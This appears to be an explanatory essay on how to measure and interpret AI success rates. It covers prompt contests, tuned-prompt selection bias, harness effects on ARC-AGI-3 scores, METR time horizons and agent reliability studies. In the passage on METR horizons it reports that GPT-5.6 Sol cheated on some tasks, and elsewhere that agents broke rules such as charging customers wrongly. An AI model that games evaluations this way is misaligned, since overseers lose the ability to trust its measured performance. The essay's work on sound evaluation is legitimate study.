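Here the `B#` and its neighbour `#B` disappear, leaving seven `A#` and three `#B`. Each `#B` then moves left past every `A#` to its left. Two pass three `A#` each, and the last passes five. That makes 12 steps (11 swaps and one cancellation), and the answer is three `#B` followed by seven `A#`.

According to the newsletter item *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, the best models at first solved about 10% of the puzzles, and entrants passed 90% within 48 hours. Taelin announced that an entrant called Bob, or futuristfrog, had won. His announcement doesn't give the winning score, but the rules required at least 45 out of 50, which has an exact 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%.

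### What the winning prompt showed

The prompt can't have contained the answers, because the tester drew the rows at random from about 16.8 million possible rows of twelve symbols after the entrants had written their prompts. No one retrained the model, so whatever it needed beyond the prompt's 8,000 tokens was already in the model.

The prompt didn't have to supply a method, because Taelin's rules already contain a complete one that a solver only has to keep applying. A prompt could still make the method easier to follow. One entrant got 11 of 12 puzzles right with GPT-4 using a prompt that apparently had the model replace the puzzle's symbols with others. This may help because models read text in fragments, which needn't line up with the puzzle's symbols. If so, the prompt made the puzzle easier for the model to read, much as larger print would for a person with poor eyesight.

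The choice of model mattered too. One entrant who succeeded with a Claude 3 model, apparently Opus, couldn't reach 10 out of 12 with the cheaper Claude 3 Sonnet, however he changed the prompt. If the prompt alone explained his success, it should have worked with Sonnet too.

All this supports giving the model credit for following the rules accurately. The prompt's author deserves credit for finding a method that led the model to make few mistakes, which the model evidently didn't find for itself with the plain prompts. Reusing the tuned prompt on more puzzles of this kind should give a success rate of about 90%. The 10% rate with the plain prompts is probably a better guide to how the model would do on an unfamiliar puzzle with nobody to tune the prompt.

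Before the contest ended, Taelin said that a win wouldn't mean GPTs could solve the puzzle in general. Suppose a model makes a mistake with the same probability at every step and never corrects one. To solve a 12-step puzzle 90% of the time, it must get each step right 99.1% of the time. A row of twenty symbols can take 100 steps, and at that accuracy the model would finish correctly only 42% of the time. So the win refuted the prediction that no prompt would work at twelve symbols, but it didn't refute the same prediction for longer rows.

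Help is more suspect when someone gives it after seeing the model's answer. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes a fill-in-the-blank exercise in Ancient Greek, where a word's accents can change with the words around it. Claude Opus 4.6 changed some of the accents correctly but missed others. It corrected them after the challenge's organiser prodded it several times, but he knew which answers were wrong and when to stop.

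Prodding a model after each wrong answer can guarantee success even if the model has no ability at the task. Suppose a tester knows the answer to a question with four options and says "try again" after every wrong guess. A guesser who doesn't know the answer but never repeats an option will get it right by the fourth try, because the tester's knowledge determines when the guessing stops.

In April 2026 the organiser asked other people to get the right answers from Opus 4.6 without knowing any Greek themselves. He received a little over twenty submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Many people asked the model to check its work, or to write many answers and pick the best. He thought they did worse on average than they would have with the original prompt.

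But he had better evidence that Opus 4.6 had learned the rules. When he translated the passage into English and asked the model to translate it back into Greek, it got all the accents right. The English text contains no Greek accents, so the model must have supplied them. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released just over a week after the challenge began, failed the exercise at first but got it right without help once he turned on its setting for longer reasoning.

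### The best of twenty prompts

A tuned prompt may also only appear to raise the success rate. Suppose someone writes twenty prompts for a puzzle and tries each five times. Every prompt has a true success rate of 30%, but the tester doesn't know this. For any one of them, the chance of at least three successes in five is 16.3%. The chance that at least one of the twenty does that well is

1 − (1 − 0.163)^20 ≈ 97%.

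The tester will almost certainly find a prompt that seems to work at least 60% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of prompts, with the best prompt's average apparent success rate in the last column.

| Prompts tried, five attempts each | Chance that at least one scores 3 of 5 or better | Average score of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30% |
| 5 | 59% | 54% |
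| 20 | 97% | 70% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 83% |

All the prompts in this example are equally good, so tuning hasn't improved the model's success rate. In practice, some prompts are better than others. Even switching from polite to commanding wording can change the success rate on a particular question. But five attempts per prompt aren't enough to find the better prompts reliably. If one prompt had a true success rate of 60% and the other nineteen had 30%, a tester who broke ties at random would pick the better one only about a third of the time.

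The remedy is to choose a prompt, then run it again and count only the new attempts. A prompt with a true rate of 30% has only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding at least 25 times in 50 new attempts. The choice has to come before this final test, because a tester who runs 50 new attempts with each of the twenty prompts and reports only the best will still overstate its rate, though by much less.

Rerunning a prompt on the same items doesn't show whether it works on others. A prompt that includes the answers will succeed every time, and so may one whose hints happen to suit five particular puzzles. Testing for this requires held-out items of the same kind as those in the claim. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* suggests a version of this test for the Greek exercise, in which people would write a prompt without seeing the exercise used to test it. The organiser expected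 disputes over whether some methods, such as pasting the accent rules into the prompt, counted as cheating.

Taelin's contest used random puzzles for the final test, but entrants could submit as many prompts as they liked. A prompt with a true success rate of 80% has about a 5% chance of getting at least 45 of 50 puzzles right. With twenty such prompts, each tested on its own fifty puzzles, the chance that at least one would qualify is about 63%. The winning prompt's true rate may therefore have been somewhat below 90%. But luck can't explain the whole improvement from 10%, because a prompt with a true rate of 50% would qualify only about twice in a billion tests.

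### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The same argument now extends to the harness, the software that passes a task to a model and carries out the actions the model chooses. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the harness ARC Prize calls Standard and 99.9% with the one it calls Provider Adapter. These scores compare how many actions the model and people need, so unlike with a usual success rate, a model can finish a game and still lose points for wasting moves.

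Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, whereas the Provider Adapter also gave it stored reasoning and summaries. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
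| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are each the best of six and come from different levels of effort, but this matters little because the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it lost less when there was no private reasoning to discard.

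Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for keeping a model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI saw an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work out each game afresh at every move because the official harness had discarded its earlier reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommended testing models with the settings used in OpenAI's own products.

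According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same simple interface and have to choose for themselves what to write down, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It now publishes both scores, and it calls Astra's results a major milestone but declines to call Astra a general intelligence. OpenAI cited the 99.9% in its launch announcement to say that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

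The higher score seems a fair measure of what Astra can do. The Provider Adapter stores and summarises what the model has seen and thought, but it contains no hints about the games. OpenAI studied the settings with an older model on the public games, while both of Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's semi-private set, so the improvement wasn't limited to the games used for tuning. A person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. Taking that memory away from a model tests how well it copes by writing notes, which is a different ability.

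The 62.7% is still the relevant score for someone who plans to use Astra in software that discards its reasoning. Comparing models also requires testing them under the same conditions. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

### What counts as one attempt

A model may write a draft, find a mistake and start again before it answers. Taelin's rules counted all of this as one attempt if it fit in a single reply, and he told entrants to ask the model to review its errors. If a user instead asked for three separate replies and picked the correct one, most people would count three attempts.

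Suppose each draft a model writes has a 50% chance of being right, and the model always recognises a correct draft. If it is allowed up to three drafts before answering, it will answer correctly 87.5% of the time. A tester who sees only the final answers will record a success rate of 87.5% per attempt, which is the chance that a user gets a right answer. A tester who counts every draft will record 50%, which is also correct but is the chance that a single draft is right.

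How to count a restart depends on who decides to stop the attempt and what they know. When the model restarts because it has found a mistake, the checking is part of its performance. A tester who knows the answer and tells the model to restart has contributed information that a real user may not have, so each answer should count as a separate attempt. A program that restarts the model automatically is part of the system under test, as long as the user will have the same program. This includes a program that runs tests on the model's code, but not one that compares the answer with the answer key.

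By this rule, a system that calls a model hundreds of times can still make a single attempt. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes such a system for an earlier set of ARC puzzles. The system used prompts to revise and pool solutions, and it solved 53.6% of the puzzles, compared with 18% for the best language models on their own. The contest allowed up to $10,000 in fees for 500 puzzles, or $20 each. The 53.6% is a fair score for the whole system, but calling it Sonnet 3.5's success rate would mislead someone who planned to ask Sonnet once.

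A success rate should be reported with the limits on each attempt, because one attempt can contain so much work. One prompt in Taelin's contest was tested with a model that could write only 4,096 tokens per reply. The model got 8 of 12 puzzles right, a success rate of 67%. It got one wrong and ran out of space on the other three. Leaving out those three would raise the rate to 89%, but that is probably higher than the model would score with more space, because the unfinished puzzles needed the longest answers.

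### Help for people and for models

People also get help before a test, such as instructions, examples and the chance to ask what a question means. If a study gives people a practice round but gives the model only the question, adding a few worked examples to the prompt makes the comparison fairer.

People can get good at a test without getting much better at what it is meant to measure, so more practice isn't always fairer. *Turing tests in Chinese rooms* (2019) points out that native English speakers sometimes score lower on English proficiency tests than non-native speakers who have practised them a lot. Nobody concludes that the native speakers know less English. A prompt tuned for months on one benchmark may give a model the same kind of advantage over people who see the test for the first time.

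Critics can also judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Taelin was confident that an average child could learn his puzzle, and that a dedicated adult could solve rows of twenty symbols almost every time. His evidence was that human calculators once multiplied 20-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but those people did arithmetic for a living. A fair test of his claim would give people the rules and some worked examples, then have them solve new rows. They should have a pencil, because the model can write down every step.

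Tools make the biggest difference. Taelin banned running code because a short program solves the puzzle every time, and a person with that program would also get every row right. ARC Prize also tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the guards would move. The people who played the games had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of Astra and its tools. An employer who would give a worker the same tools should test both the worker and the model with them.

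## Whether occasional success soon becomes reliable success

An employer may not yet want to use a model that completes a task half the time, but will want to know how soon some model will complete it 95% of the time. If that takes only months, occasional success is an early warning, and a government that waits for reliable success has less time to prepare. If it takes many years, a low success threshold leads people to prepare too early.

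Individual cases give mixed evidence. In Alexander's bet on image generators, nearly three years passed between Imagen's one clearly correct scene and GPT-4o's five correct scenes on the first try. On AISI's simulated company network, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in one report and 6 of 10 in another a month later, though ten attempts are too few to show a real improvement.

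### From 50% to 80% on METR's tasks

We can roughly measure the delay using METR's time horizons. For a given task length, they show when a model first succeeded half the time and when a later model first succeeded 80% of the time.

Models took about eight months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of about three hours. On METR's chart, o3 (April 2025) has a 50% horizon of 121 minutes, and GPT-5 (August 2025) has one of 214 minutes. The early version of Mythos Preview that METR added in May 2026 has an 80% horizon of 186 minutes, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

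The table adds two shorter task lengths. Its 50% horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Its 80% horizons come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026.

| Task length | First measured model to reach it at 50% | First measured model to reach it at 80% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 minutes | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 8 months |
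| 90 minutes | o3, April 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 10 months |
| 3.1 hours | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 months |

A delay of this size is what we should expect from the growth of the horizons. If both horizons double every *D* days, and the 50% horizon is *r* times the 80% horizon, then

delay = *D* × log₂(*r*).

Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days and ratios of roughly 4 to 10 for recent models, which implies a delay of 8 to 14 months. METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which would shorten the delay to 6 to 10 months.

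Under the formula, the delay stays the same as long as *D* and *r* do. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, so the delay doesn't seem to be shrinking. A test in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* supports a constant ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. METR hid each family of similar tasks in turn and checked how well various curves predicted a model's results on the hidden tasks. The best predictions came from a logistic curve that falls equally steeply for every model, which makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for all of them.

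If success rates on a task take 8 to 10 months to rise from 50% to 80%, they would take about 17 to 21 months to rise from 50% to 95%. This estimate uses METR's curve, on which a model's odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^β, where *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* grows at a steady rate and β stays the same, the logarithm of the odds rises steadily. The odds are 1 to 1 at a success rate of 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 19 to 1 at 95%. Since log 19 is about 2.1 times log 4, reaching 95% takes about 2.1 times as long as reaching 80%.

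Nobody has measured a 95% horizon, and the real delay could be longer. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and its curve doesn't predict these failures. If they persist as models improve, the last few percentage points will take longer than the curve implies.

### How uncertain the delay is

Metavert lists a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. If the true value was 1.6 hours, o3 had reached a 50% horizon that long twelve months earlier. If it was 6.7 hours, the first model to reach a 50% horizon that long was Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months earlier. So the eight-month delay could be anywhere from two to twelve months, even if the 50% horizons are exactly right.

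METR's older and newer horizons probably aren't comparable, because METR has changed both its tasks and its calculations. In January 2026, it enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214. With the old figure, GPT-5 would fall short of 3.1 hours, the first model to pass would be Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the delay would be five months. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by making the curves too shallow. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. The 214-minute figure was calculated before the correction, and a 20% cut would again put GPT-5 below 3.1 hours.

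Errors in the task lengths also affect the estimated delay. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. It found that these errors tend to make 80% horizons too short and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 76. The ratio between the two falls from 10 to 6. If horizons double every 129 days, the formula then gives a delay of 11 months instead of 14.

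No newer model has usable figures for both its 50% and 80% horizons. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if the runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it gave no 80% horizon.

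Even an exact figure for the delay between 50% and 80% would not show how long success on a particular task takes to become reliable. GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon. If a later model still failed those and solved all the others every time, its average would be only about 67%. To reach 80%, it would also have to solve about 40% of the tasks that GPT-5 never solved. The delay therefore includes the time models took to learn tasks they had never solved, as well as the time they took to become more consistent.

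### How training makes success more frequent

There is good reason to expect occasional success to become frequent. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely.

Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of success on a problem. A model that starts with a success rate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) reaches 64% after four rounds and 97% after eight. A model that never succeeds stays at zero, because doubling zero odds changes nothing. Real training is less regular, but it also needs some successes to reward. In 16 attempts, a model with a 10% success rate has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model with a 0.1% success rate has less than a 2% chance.

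Reinforcement learning may make a model more consistent at what it can already do occasionally without teaching it much new. Yue and colleagues tested this using pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models from several families with the same models after reinforcement learning, on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but when each model had many attempts, the base models solved more of the problems at least once.

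It may seem odd that training can raise single-attempt success and lower pass@k. This example with two problems and invented success rates shows how it can happen:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training has made success on Problem A nearly reliable, but the model has stopped using whatever approach occasionally solved Problem B.

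Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

The finding is mostly encouraging evidence that occasional success will become reliable. It suggests that reinforcement learning makes some occasional successes frequent, which is why single-attempt accuracy rises, but that others disappear. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may be no closer to solving it reliably after training.

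One reply is that the base models' success at large *k* was partly luck. Researchers proposed the metric CoT-Pass@k to exclude lucky guesses, but its AI judges barely check the reasoning, so it can't show how much of the success was luck. Guessing also can't easily explain the results on programming problems.

Another reply is that better training can teach a model more. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues' conclusion. A curriculum gives the model problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could help when a model starts with no chance of solving a hard problem, because learning to solve easier ones may lead it to solve the hard one occasionally, which gives the training a success to reward.

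Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a way to check answers. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked, and a program scores METR's tasks. A good legal opinion or a sensible research plan is much harder to reward automatically, so there is less reason to expect occasional success at such work to become reliable quickly.

### Whether agents have become more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked directly for improvements in reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the airline part of *τ-bench*, but they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

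They used twelve measures, in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or the format of the data changes.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as by charging a customer the wrong amount, and how much harm this does.

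Each agent attempted every task five times with identical wording, and the researchers also tested five rewordings of each request. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and very little on GAIA. Newer models were better at judging their own chances of success and broke fewer rules, but they still often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their attempts vary more.

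These results seem to contradict METR's rising 80% horizons, but the two studies measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is

(2*p* − 1)².

This measure is 100% for an agent that always succeeds and for one that always fails. The table compares it with pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times in a row.

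| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 3% |
| 80% | 36% | 33% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it 80% of the time becomes much more useful, but its outcome consistency falls from 100% to 36%. Progress on tasks an agent could never solve before can therefore hide progress on tasks it used to solve half the time. Outcome consistency also makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The other measures include whether the agent takes the same steps each time, which many users don't care about as long as the result is right.

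Consistency must eventually rise if accuracy keeps rising. The average of several numbers' squares is never less than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with an average success rate of 95% across all tasks must have an outcome consistency of at least 81%. Rabanser and colleagues' results show that agents were still inconsistent at the accuracy they had reached by mid-2026, but the results don't show that agents will remain inconsistent.

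Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a higher average will be more dependable in every way. Most of the agents handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. An agent that succeeded in all of a company's trials could still fail with customers who worded their requests differently.

The results also come from only two benchmarks, with one set-up on each. Consistent success has become much more common on the business tasks of Thinkingbox-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 of the 507 tasks in all twenty attempts, and the newer Opus 5 solved 241.

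### Research tasks at OpenAI

The best evidence that reliable success can stall comes from real research tasks, which are less tidy than benchmark tasks. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the 80% horizon of its models on such tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the longest 80% horizon rose from 66 minutes with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to about three hours with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

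If Naam is right, models were no closer in July than in January to an 80% success rate on a research task that takes a person half an hour. The formula for the delay assumes that horizons keep doubling, so it wouldn't apply. A 50% success rate on such a task in January would have been a poor guide to when a model would do it reliably.

But this is one person's reading of one company's chart, and it covers only six months. The tasks may also have changed. If researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even though the models would do better on the old tasks. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to give its newer models the same tasks it gave the older ones.

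The kind of task could also explain the difference. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas real research depends more on knowledge of earlier work and on judgments that are hard to score. METR found that time horizons in other fields also grow exponentially but differ greatly in length.

A government that wants warning of automated attacks on computer networks therefore has good reason to act when models succeed half the time, or even less often. Many steps in an attack are easy to check automatically, and on METR's tasks success rates rose from 50% to 80% in less than a year. A laboratory that wants to hand over its research to models has much less reason to expect such a fast rise, and should track how often successive models complete a fixed set of its own tasks.
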